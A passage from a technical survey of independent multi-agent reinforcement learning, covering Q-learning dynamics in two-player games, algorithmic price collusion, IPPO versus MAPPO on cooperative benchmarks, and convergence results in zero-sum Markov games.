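Rising estimates have the opposite effect. If both actions earn more than Row expects, the estimate for whichever action Row plays goes up, so Row plays that action more often and its estimate rises above the other's.

When both players slide at once, the outcome can depend on how one defines the limit of infinitely small updates. Wunder and colleagues keep the updates separate and let their size shrink. They support their theorems with proof sketches and simulations.

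### Six kinds of game

They group games by their equilibria, then split each group by whether some non-equilibrium cell pays both players more than the equilibrium does, or more than the lowest-paying equilibrium if there are several. In the games below, that cell is always the top left.

| Game | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Equilibria | Better cell for both? | Q-learners |
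|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | one mixed | no | approach it |
| Spoiled child | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | one mixed | yes | never settle |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | two pure, one mixed | no | settle on a pure one |
| Chicken | 15, 15 | 1, 20 | 20, 1 | 0, 0 | two pure, one mixed | yes | settle on a pure one or cycle |
| Deadlock | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | one pure | no | settle on it |
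| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | one pure | yes | settle on it or oscillate |

In matching pennies, Q-learners do better than plain gradient learners, which only circle the equilibrium. The Q-learners also cycle through the four joint actions, but on each lap exploration brings their estimates for the preferred and neglected actions slightly closer together, so the cycle shrinks. How often they play each action over a short period converges, but freezing the estimates and deploying the greedy policies would still give two pure strategies, which are as exploitable as possible in this game.

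The spoiled child game also has only a mixed equilibrium. The parent (Row) chooses to spoil or punish, and the child (Column) chooses to behave or misbehave. At the equilibrium, the parent spoils half the time and the child behaves two thirds of the time, and their average payoffs are 2/3 and 3/2, respectively. As the learners' estimates fall towards those values, at some point the parent prefers to spoil and the child prefers to behave. Those actions give them payoffs of 1 and 2, so their estimates rise again. Then the child discovers through exploration that misbehaving yields 3, the parent starts to punish, and the cycle repeats.

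In chicken, whether the learners settle depends on the starting values. In the runs that cycled, the learners' average payoff was at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium.

### An outdated value brings cooperation back

The prisoner's dilemma gives the most surprising result. In this version, defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, so a gradient learner moves steadily towards defection. But in Wunder and colleagues' simulation, two Q-learners with ε = 0.1 cooperated most of the time, in a chaotic pattern that never repeated exactly. They averaged 2.75 and 2.45, far above the equilibrium payoff of 1.

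This happens because a player updates its estimate for an action only when it plays that action. While both players mostly cooperate, cooperation earns 2.85 on average (below 3 because the partner sometimes explores) and defection earns 3.85. But each player defects in only 5% of rounds, so its estimate for defection rises slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate takes about 110 rounds to rise from 2.1 to 2.85. Then one player switches to defection, which lowers the other's estimates until that player defects too.

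If both players defect while all their estimates are 2, defection earns only 1.15, so its estimate falls at a rate of 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. Cooperation would earn even less, 0.15, but the players rarely try it, so its estimate falls at a rate of only 0.05 × 1.85 = 0.09. Defection's estimate quickly drops below cooperation's, and the players go back to cooperating.

Mutual defection lasts only once the estimates have dropped below about 1.21, where the estimate for cooperation would fall faster. Learners with low starting values reach this range and stay there. Other learners never reach it, and their spells of cooperation last longer the less they explore. As the exploration rate ε goes to zero, the share of time they spend cooperating approaches 100%.

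Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, reach a similar result using a different approximation. In their game, two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money. If both learners start with the same estimates, they always end up keeping it when the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). Below that rate, some starting estimates lead them to end up cooperating most of the time.

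| Growth factor g | Exploration rate that rules out cooperation | Time spent cooperating at 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 67% | 99% |

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but each one's rewards depend on what the other does, so their errors are correlated and they tend to switch actions together. The effect disappears if a learner updates every action's estimate at the same speed, however rarely it plays that action.

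### Softmax exploration

Equal update speeds are also the key assumption in the standard analysis of Boltzmann, or softmax, exploration, where the policy changes smoothly with the estimates. With two actions, the log-odds of the first are L = (Q₁ − Q₂)/T, where T is the temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, combine this with the Q-learning update and, after rescaling time, obtain

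dL/dt = Δ − TL

where Δ is again the first action's lead in expected payoff. Natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus of weight T follows the same equation. Without the T term, it is the replicator equation, a link that Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts described in 2003.

The extra term makes any region of starting points shrink over time instead of keeping its volume. In a two-by-two game, the learners' strategies move in a plane, where a flow that shrinks every area can't contain a closed loop. The strategies must therefore converge to a fixed point at any positive temperature.

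Independent Q-learners may take a long time to converge. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, learners near the equilibrium get 47% closer to it on each lap around it if T = 0.1, but only 6% closer if T = 0.01. Kianercy and Galstyan suspect that the endless cycles reported in an earlier paper by Tuyls and others were actually slow convergence.

A fixed temperature also moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium, unless each player plays all its actions equally often at that equilibrium. At the resting point, each player's strategy is a softmax of its expected payoffs. Economists call this point a quantal response equilibrium.

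| Game and probabilities shown | Nash equilibrium | Resting point, T = 1 | Resting point, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies: heads, heads | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Spoiled child: spoil, behave | 50%, 67% | 41%, 55% | 47%, 66% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate, cooperate | 0%, 0% | 27%, 27% | under 0.01% each |

In this model, softmax learners settle in the spoiled child game, whereas ε-greedy learners never do. Softmax learners also don't oscillate in the prisoner's dilemma.

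When a game has several equilibria, the temperature determines the number of resting points. In the coordination game that pays 10 for a match, the only resting point above T = 5 is the even split. Below T = 5, that point becomes unstable and two others appear, one near each pure equilibrium. At T = 2, learners at one of those points play the same action about 99% of the time. If the two players use different temperatures, some games with a single equilibrium have extra resting points that don't correspond to any equilibrium.

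An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimates at different speeds. In 2005, Leslie and Collins corrected for this by dividing each update by the probability of the action played. They proved that learners with this correction converge to a resting point of this kind in two-player zero-sum games and common-payoff games. In 2021, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove extended the zero-sum result, for the idealised equation, to networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero. In other games with more players or actions, shrinking volume doesn't rule out cycles or chaos.

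Without the correction, softmax exploration can also sustain cooperation. A softmax learner tries an action less often the lower its estimated value, so it is slow to correct an estimate that is too low. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) cites a result by Dolgopolov that memoryless softmax learners can end up cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma as exploration vanishes, but only if they learn fast enough.

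### Prices above the competitive level

Price competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma with more actions, and *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) draws this parallel with Wunder and colleagues' work. Two firms earn the most together if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two independent Q-learners choose repeatedly among 15 prices. Each learner observed both prices from the previous round, so it had 225 possible states. Exploration faded to zero over time.

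*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. The learners' prices averaged about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

The learners may still have reached an equilibrium. Learners that remember the last prices are playing a repeated game, where a high price can be an equilibrium if each firm would punish the other for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their learners had learned to do this. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level.

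Theory shows that some independent learners can reach collusive equilibria. In *Deep Learning to Collude*, Possnig studies actor-critic and gradient methods whose policies depend on a state, such as the last price. These learners have a positive chance of reaching an equilibrium, possibly with a small error, if it is stable under a process in which players gradually move towards their best responses. They never settle at an unstable one. These results apply to both collusive and competitive equilibria, but Possnig leaves open which collusive equilibria are stable. The results also don't cover the tabular ε-greedy learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

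Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, argue instead that learners charge high prices because they have explored too little. They study memoryless ε-greedy Q-learners in a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and a simple pricing game. Without exploration, the learners can get stuck on any common price. With a small, constant amount of exploration, they keep moving between these resting states. Leaving the most stable state at the competitive price takes at least two exploratory moves, while a single one can start a shift away from any other. At ε = 0.01, two exploratory moves are roughly a hundred times less likely than one. As ε goes to zero, the share of time the learners spend at the competitive price, which is the strict equilibrium, therefore approaches 100%.

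This seems to contradict Wunder and colleagues, whose learners cooperate nearly all the time as ε goes to zero. The likely explanation is that the two analyses take their limits in a different order. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed, so if exploration is rare enough, the estimates settle completely between exploratory moves. Wunder and colleagues first make the learning steps infinitely small, so the effects of many exploratory moves accumulate before the estimates settle. A real run falls between these limits and has finite length. In Xu and Zhao's simulations with small constant exploration, the learners reached the competitive price when the discount factor was below about 0.75, but not reliably above that.

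### Collusion or too little exploration?

For memoryless learners, recent evidence mostly supports Xu and Zhao's explanation. These learners can't punish a rival for its last price, because they don't observe it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that their prices are lower when they explore more and when they update their prices at different times, both of which should weaken spontaneous coupling. With no synchrony, the outcome was close to competitive. Very high exploration raised average prices again, but only because the learners chose high prices at random. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports work in which Q-learners with enough ε-greedy exploration showed no collusion.

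To test whether learners with memory really deter undercutting, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and examined the final policies. As in the original pattern, the rival cut its price after a forced undercut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, but it also did so after a forced price increase in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of last prices led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the firms would have returned there after any disturbance.

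Calvano and colleagues' one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a firm that played a full best response to its partner's fixed policy would have earned 17.5% more on average. Both firms were already playing a best response in only one pair, so by this measure almost none of the pairs had reached an equilibrium, even of the repeated game. Longer training may reduce this gain, which was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies stabilised, as in the original experiment.

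The learned behaviour also depended heavily on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from different runs, prices, which had been two thirds of the way to the monopoly level, fell to 13% of the way. When they paired the learners with a firm programmed to charge a high price until undercut and then punish forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds. The learners had rarely visited most states late in training, so much of their policy rested on old or untested estimates.

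Both explanations can be true of the same algorithm. Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners with memory have a positive chance of locking in a high price simply because they never try undercutting it during exploration. They can lock in the competitive price in the same way. But under other conditions on the estimates, the learners' policies are genuine punishment strategies, which form an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

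Cooperation can persist under constant exploration when learners have memory. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) had learners that remember one round play the prisoner's dilemma for 200 million rounds, with exploration rates of 10% to 20%. In a large share of the settings tested, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative strategies, mainly "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise.

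Meylahn and Schäfer predict which strategy dominates by comparing how large an error in the estimates would dislodge each one. With 10% exploration and the payoffs in the table above, their formula predicts permanent defection for every discount factor. If the payoff were 3.5 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and 0.5 instead of 1 for mutual defection, it would predict win-stay, lose-shift for any discount factor above about 0.42. Win-stay, lose-shift can itself be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so cooperation in that case is not simply the result of a failure to explore.

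Other learning algorithms give mixed results in pricing games. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), PPO moved towards the one-shot equilibrium instead of sustaining high prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that deep reinforcement learners reached collusive prices in some runs, and did so faster than Q-learning. They still needed about 50,000 rounds, or more than five years if firms changed prices hourly.

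## How well do independent learners do when agents share a goal?

Unlike competing pricing algorithms, agents with a common payoff can't gain by undercutting each other, and the tendency towards pure strategies does them little harm. If a team randomises, its expected reward is an average over the cells of the payoff matrix, so it can't exceed the reward in the best cell. No agent can gain by leaving the best cell, so that cell is also a pure equilibrium. A team therefore loses nothing by settling on the fixed actions that lead to the best cell, but it may instead settle on a pure equilibrium with a lower reward.

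### Choosing between equal equilibria

Claus and Boutilier first tested independent Q-learners on the coordination game that pays 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The learners used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature. If they had explored entirely at random, each player's estimates for both actions would have approached 5, and neither player would have had a reason to prefer one action. In 100 trials of 50 rounds, the learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria about half the time. Their estimates tended towards 10 for the actions they settled on and towards 0 for the others.

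Joint-action learners, which also observe the partner's actions, did only slightly better than independent learners. They learn a value for each pair of actions, then weight those values by how often the partner has played each action. This gives nearly the same estimate of an action's value that an independent learner gets by averaging its own rewards.

### When the best action looks bad

Coordination is harder when agents are penalized for mismatched actions. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, each cell shows the reward both players receive, and k is zero or negative.

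| | Column: 0 | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Row: 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row: 2** | k | 0 | 10 |

The two cells with a reward of 10 are the best equilibria, and the middle cell is a safe but inferior one. Early in training the partner acts almost at random, so actions 0 and 2 earn about (10 + k)/3 on average, while action 1 earns about 2/3. With no penalty (k = 0), actions 0 and 2 look better, at 3.33. At k = −8 all three actions look equal. At k = −100 actions 0 and 2 average about −30, so both players settle on action 1. A player that then tries another action alone gets 0 instead of 2.

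Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often the players reached a cell with a payoff of 10, and at 100 they were virtually certain to end up in the safe cell. The published curve is for joint-action learners, but the same general pattern holds for independent ones.

The climbing game has a single best cell, which pays 11.

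| | Column: 0 | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row: 1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row: 2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In this experiment the temperature started at 10,000, which makes the players' choices almost random. Their early estimates therefore tend towards the average of each row or column:

| Action | Average reward for Row | Average reward for Column |
|---|---|---|
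| 0 | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| 1 | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both players must choose action 0 to get the best outcome, but it looks like the worst action to Row and the second worst to Column. It would become Row's best choice only if Column played it about 61% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other actions. For it to become Column's best choice, Row would have to play it about 65% of the time, also splitting the rest evenly.

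Both players therefore start by favouring action 2, which gives a reward of 5. This isn't an equilibrium, because Row could get 6 by switching to action 1. But while Column is still exploring, Row's action 1 sometimes meets Column's action 0, which gives −30. If Column splits its exploration evenly, switching raises Row's expected reward only once Column plays action 2 more than 92% of the time. As exploration fades, Row switches to action 1, Column follows, and they stay there with a reward of 7. To reach the reward of 11, both would have to switch at once, since switching alone gives −30. Su and colleagues' independent Q-learners got stuck in a similar way.

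This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner's estimate of an action's value averages over the partner's actions, so the learner favours an action that does fairly well with many of them over one that gives the highest reward when the partner picks the matching action.

Claus and Boutilier also state a theorem that covers both kinds of learner. The probability that the players are at a pure equilibrium approaches 1 if the learning rate shrinks suitably, every action keeps being tried, and exploration fades to zero. They argue informally that, away from equilibrium, some player will eventually sample a better reply often enough to adopt it while the partner's strategy stays the same. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they will reach. They also warn that convergence may be slow, because exploration and learning rates both shrink over time.

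More information about the partner helps only if it changes how the agent explores. In the penalty game with k = −10, joint-action learners with ordinary exploration sometimes ended with a payoff of 10 and sometimes with 2. Claus and Boutilier then had them value each action as if the partner would play the best response to it. This did badly, because actions 0 and 2 both looked worth 10 and the players couldn't coordinate on one. When the learners also considered how likely the partner was to play that response, they reached 10 every time. An independent learner can't do this, because it doesn't estimate a value for each pair of actions.

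### Convergence without a promise of quality

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the convergence result to games with many states. It studies Markov potential games, which include every game with a shared reward. These games have a function Φ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's return when that agent alone changes its policy.

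Every such game has a pure equilibrium. If the agents start with policies that maximise Φ and one agent switches to a deterministic best response to the others, its return can't fall, so neither can Φ, which stays at its maximum. Repeating this for each agent in turn gives deterministic policies that still maximise Φ, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

The definition also explains why independent gradient steps work. Each agent's gradient is its component of the gradient of Φ, so when all the agents step at once, they take one step uphill on Φ, as a single central learner would. With small enough steps, Φ never falls, even though every agent's environment is changing. Where no small change raises Φ, each agent is already playing a best response, because a single-agent problem of this kind has no suboptimal local maxima.

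With exact gradients, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². When agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by four in the first case and by 64 in the second. Both results guarantee an approximate equilibrium at some point during training, but not necessarily at the end.

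The bounds are very conservative. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that each choose among four locations and earn more in crowded ones, but are all penalised if more than four choose the same location. The theorem's bound on the step size here is about 0.00000001, but with a step size of 0.0001 the agents converged to the same deterministic equilibrium in all ten runs. At 0.001 they no longer converged consistently.

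Agents can lack a common interest even when their actions don't affect the current reward. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 in one state and agent B earns 2 in the other, and the state changes only if their actions differ. Each agent prefers the state where it earns 2, so in either state one agent wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ. This is the conflict in matching pennies, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

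*Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimating the gradients usually requires a simulator or some coordination between agents. Its actor-critic learners see only the state and their own rewards. Each learner updates its value estimates faster than its policy, so the estimates can keep up as the policies change.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The policies converge to the set of joint policies whose potential is at least as high as that of the worst approximate equilibrium. If a team's payoff at that equilibrium were 5, the set would include every combination of policies with a payoff of 5 or more, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Convergence to approximate equilibria requires further assumptions about the game.

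We can't tell from either result how good the equilibrium will be. In the climbing game, plain gradient learners that start with equal probabilities on all actions also end at a payoff of 7, which is consistent with the theorem. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how much worse than the best outcome an equilibrium can be in these games, and whether most starting points lead to pure equilibria.

Agents that see what their teammates have just chosen before they act can be guaranteed to reach the best outcome, but they have to communicate. According to Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, it is still an open question whether trust-region methods can guarantee this for agents that act separately. These methods limit how far each update moves a policy, and they inspired PPO.

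### Independent PPO in StarCraft

Researchers long took such problems as a reason to train cooperative agents centrally. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) challenged that view in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, using a popular benchmark in which a team of units with limited sight fights the game's built-in AI for a shared reward. On some of the hardest maps, independent PPO (IPPO) beat both MAPPO, its counterpart with a centralised critic, and QMIX, which combines the agents' action values into one team value during training.

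*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) then repeated the comparison with a better-designed centralised critic. The table gives median win rates in per cent.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |
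| 27m vs 30m | – | – | 70 | 94 | 39 |

The large lead of 2020 disappeared. IPPO came within four percentage points of MAPPO on 22 of the 23 maps, all except 27m vs 30m, in which 27 marines fight 30.

The critic's input may be part of the explanation. The game supplies a global state that leaves out details such as which unit the agent controls and which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues found that a critic given only this state did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations into one input also worked badly, especially for large teams. Their best critic received the global state combined with the agent's own observation, with duplicate information removed.

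IPPO's success also depends on clipping, the part of PPO that removes the incentive to move an action's probability far in one update. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that agents without it did poorly on all six maps tested, and that lowering the learning rate didn't compensate. They suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the non-stationarity their teammates cause. Yu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for MAPPO, which learned worse policies when it made larger updates or reused each batch of data too many times.

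In both studies, similar agents shared one policy network and one critic network, so they were not fully independent. Each agent acted on its own observations, but the networks learned from all the agents' experience. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) therefore classes this version of IPPO as a centralised training method. It also reports that IPPO and MAPPO typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks.

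### What a centralised critic adds

A centralised critic can help when it receives important information that the agent lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints to build a shared score. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic the player's own cards during training.

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
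| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 2.29 |

Part of the five-player gap comes from inconsistent training. The best IPPO run scored 22.54, only 0.62 below the best MAPPO run.

In StarCraft, MAPPO's centralised critic gave it an advantage over IPPO when a large team was also outnumbered. Team size alone doesn't explain the difference, since both methods had a median win rate of 100% on a map with 25 marines on each side. In Google's football simulator, each agent's observation already describes the whole state, so Yu and colleagues treated IPPO and MAPPO as the same algorithm.

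More recent results are also mixed. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned a board game that mixes cooperation and competition faster than independent learners, and it kept getting higher rewards. But in *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) found that IPPO beat MAPPO in three of eight scenarios in a battle simulator where units see only what is in front of them. They suggest, in line with Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, that a centralised critic can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates.

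Independent Q-learning seems to be a weaker baseline than IPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that it won less often and was generally less stable than IPPO across many StarCraft maps. It also trailed QMIX in several scenarios in Lee and colleagues' simulator. An exception is Atif and colleagues' small predator-prey grid, where it often beat centralised Q-learning.

Even where a centralised critic would help, it may require a lot of computation. With 100 agents that each observe 50 numbers, a critic that reads every observation needs 5,000 inputs, while an independent critic needs 50. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which models Europe's carbon market, describes IPPO as simpler to implement and better suited to large observations, because adding an agent doesn't enlarge any existing agent's network.

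### How much the benchmarks ask of a team

A tie on a benchmark is weak evidence if the task needs little coordination. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined IPPO and MAPPO policies in 37 popular scenarios, including Hanabi and fast re-creations of the StarCraft maps. They trained agents with and without memory of earlier observations. Memory reliably improved results in only 43% of scenarios, so in the rest an agent could do just as well by reacting only to what it currently saw. Teammates often coordinated through fixed habits of acting at the same moment instead of responding to each other over time.

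Only one group of tasks, a set of small particle worlds, consistently required both memory and coordination. In one, a speaker sees the goal but can't move, and a listener has to reach it using only the speaker's messages. Yu and colleagues' IPPO agents finished behind MAPPO on this task and on another that depends on communication. The differences were small, but they fit the pattern in Hanabi.

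Algorithm rankings also change between benchmarks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with leading results in StarCraft and football can do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks.

Outside benchmarks, a designer may also have to decide how much the agents share a goal. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, split a trading program into two independent learners, one that quoted prices and one that managed the risk of the resulting holdings. The split alone worked poorly. Results improved after several changes to the rewards, including one that tied each learner's reward more closely to their combined profit. Lejmi trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the improvement. No version made money on average in tests on new markets.

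The StarCraft results are weak evidence about games that penalise miscoordination, like the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found no sign of relative overgeneralisation on the StarCraft maps. They suggest that agents in a battle can replace one difficult simultaneous choice with a series of easier ones. IPPO did show the problem in their tests on a stag hunt, where hunters must attack together and lose 2 points for attacking alone. Centralised training does not reliably prevent relative overgeneralisation, since methods such as QMIX are also prone to it.

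## Do any guarantees survive in games with many states?

Unlike agents in a potential game, competing players have no shared function to increase, and in games with many states they can fail to converge. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) recounts Anne Condon's 1990 result that players can cycle forever even when they know exactly what each of their actions is worth against the other's current policy.

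Condon's result concerns simple stochastic games. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* (Gimbert and Horn, 2009) describes these as two-player zero-sum games where players take turns, see the whole state and compete over whether play reaches a target. Since only one player moves at a time, neither needs to be unpredictable, and both have optimal policies that always make the same move in a given state. The cycles therefore have a different cause from those in matching pennies, where no pure equilibrium exists.

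Two natural ways of learning can fail in these games. In one, both players compute a best response to the other's latest policy after every episode. In the other, both use policy iteration, in which they compute the value of each move under the current policies and then switch to better moves. In both cases, each player improves its policy against one that the other player is changing at the same time.

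Play converges if one player uses policy iteration while the other computes a best response in every episode. The first player then always tests its moves against that best response. Each change improves its worst-case result, so the opponent's next reply can't undo the gain.

### Why averaging stops working

The proof that average strategies approach an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games relies on payoffs being linear in each player's strategy. They no longer are when a game lasts several rounds. Suppose a player can take a reward of 1, which ends the game, or wait, which earns nothing and ends the game with probability 0.1. Always taking earns 1 and always waiting earns 0. Choosing each with probability 0.5 in every round earns 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, whereas a linear payoff would give 0.5.

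A player that always takes in half the episodes and always waits in the other half earns 0.5 on average, while its average policy would earn 0.91. The average policy's payoff can therefore be very different from the average payoff, so the argument from matrix games does not hold here.

A weaker property survives when one player's policy stays fixed. The other player then has a single-agent problem with no suboptimal local maxima, and following the gradient leads it to a best response as long as it reaches all the states that matter.

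### One slow learner and one fast learner

Daskalakis and colleagues use this property to prove that independent policy gradient can work in two-player zero-sum Markov games. Each player sees the state, its own action and the reward, and runs REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that scales each update by the episode's total reward. The setup is otherwise standard, except that one player's step size is much smaller than the other's.

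The fast player has time to get close to a best response before the slow player's policy changes much. The slow player therefore nearly always faces its worst case, and its gradient steps improve its worst-case payoff. This is an approximate version of Condon's successful pairing.

Matching pennies shows how unequal step sizes affect each player. With equal, very small steps, the two players' policies end up on a circle of radius ½ around the equilibrium. If Row's steps are 10,000 times smaller than Column's, the circle becomes an ellipse that is 100 times narrower in Row's direction. Column still swings between always playing heads and always playing tails, but Row's probability of heads stays between 49.5% and 50.5%. An opponent who knew Row's policy when it was farthest from equilibrium could win only 0.01 per round on average, while one who knew Column's could win 1.

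The theorem likewise covers only the slow player. For any ε > 0, the slow player's policies concede, on average over all episodes, at most ε more than an equilibrium policy would when each faces its strongest possible opponent. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. A policy picked at random from the run is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be. If the policies concede 0.01 too much on average, up to a tenth of them could concede 0.1 too much, including the last. Getting a good policy for the other player too requires repeating the training with the roles swapped.

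The conditions are demanding:

- Up to constants, the step sizes are ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller.
- Both players must keep exploring, and every round must have some chance of ending the game.
- Episodes must start often enough in the states that best-response play visits. If such play spends 20% of its time in a state where only 1% of episodes start, a factor of at least 20 enters the bound.
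- The players must agree in advance on who will be slow, which is a small amount of coordination.

### Q-learning at two speeds

The two speeds can also exist within each player, so that neither needs a special role. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe a decentralised form of Q-learning in which each player keeps one table for the values of its own actions, q(s, a), and another for the values of states, v(s). It chooses actions by softmax with temperature T and updates both tables:

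q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/π(a | s)) [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a′ | s) q(s, a′) − v(s) ]

Dividing by π(a | s) is Leslie and Collins's correction for unequal update speeds. The step size β shrinks faster than α, so the state values change slowly. Each state then resembles a matrix game with almost fixed payoffs, and softmax learners have time to adjust before the payoffs change.

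In two-player zero-sum games where play keeps returning to every state, the state values end up close to their equilibrium values, with an error bound proportional to the temperature T. The bound is loose, at best about 290T with two actions per player and γ = 0.9. If rewards are at most 1, values can't exceed 10, but a temperature of 0.01 only guarantees an error below 2.9. A weighted time average of each player's strategies also ends up near an equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long either result takes.

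Ozdaglar and colleagues also describe a method by Arslan and Yüksel that restricts Q-learners to pure policies. Apart from exploration, players keep their policies fixed during long phases and revise them only between phases. Each player therefore learns in a stationary environment during a phase. The method suits weakly acyclic games, which always have a pure equilibrium, so it doesn't help in matching pennies, which has none.

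### Convergence of the current policies

Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether independent policy gradient could guarantee good final policies without giving the players different roles. Researchers have since obtained such guarantees with other algorithms and greatly improved the rates. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a guarantee for two players who follow the same rule, see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards, and don't communicate. After t rounds, the players' total possible gain from switching away from their current policies is at most of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Under the previous bound for current policies in the same setting, by Cai and others (2023), the same reduction took more than a billion times as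 many rounds.

The algorithm keeps a fast running average of the observed returns, but the policies learn from a second set of values that changes more slowly. These values change only after the players have visited every state, and only by a limited amount each time. A regulariser keeps every action's probability above zero and weakens more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

Zhang's theorem assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L, whatever fixed policies the players use. This rules out games in which a player can avoid some state forever. The bound is also impractical. With two actions each, γ = 0.9, L = 9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it falls below 1 only after about 2.6 trillion rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore shows that independence is no obstacle in principle, but its guarantee is of little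 use for runs of ordinary length.

The rate cannot be improved much. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), t^(−1/4) is the best possible high-probability rate in zero-sum matrix games, which are Markov games with one state. Players who also observe each other's actions can converge faster, at t^(−1/2), so a tenfold improvement takes them only 100 times as many rounds.

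### No-regret learning is hard in general-sum games

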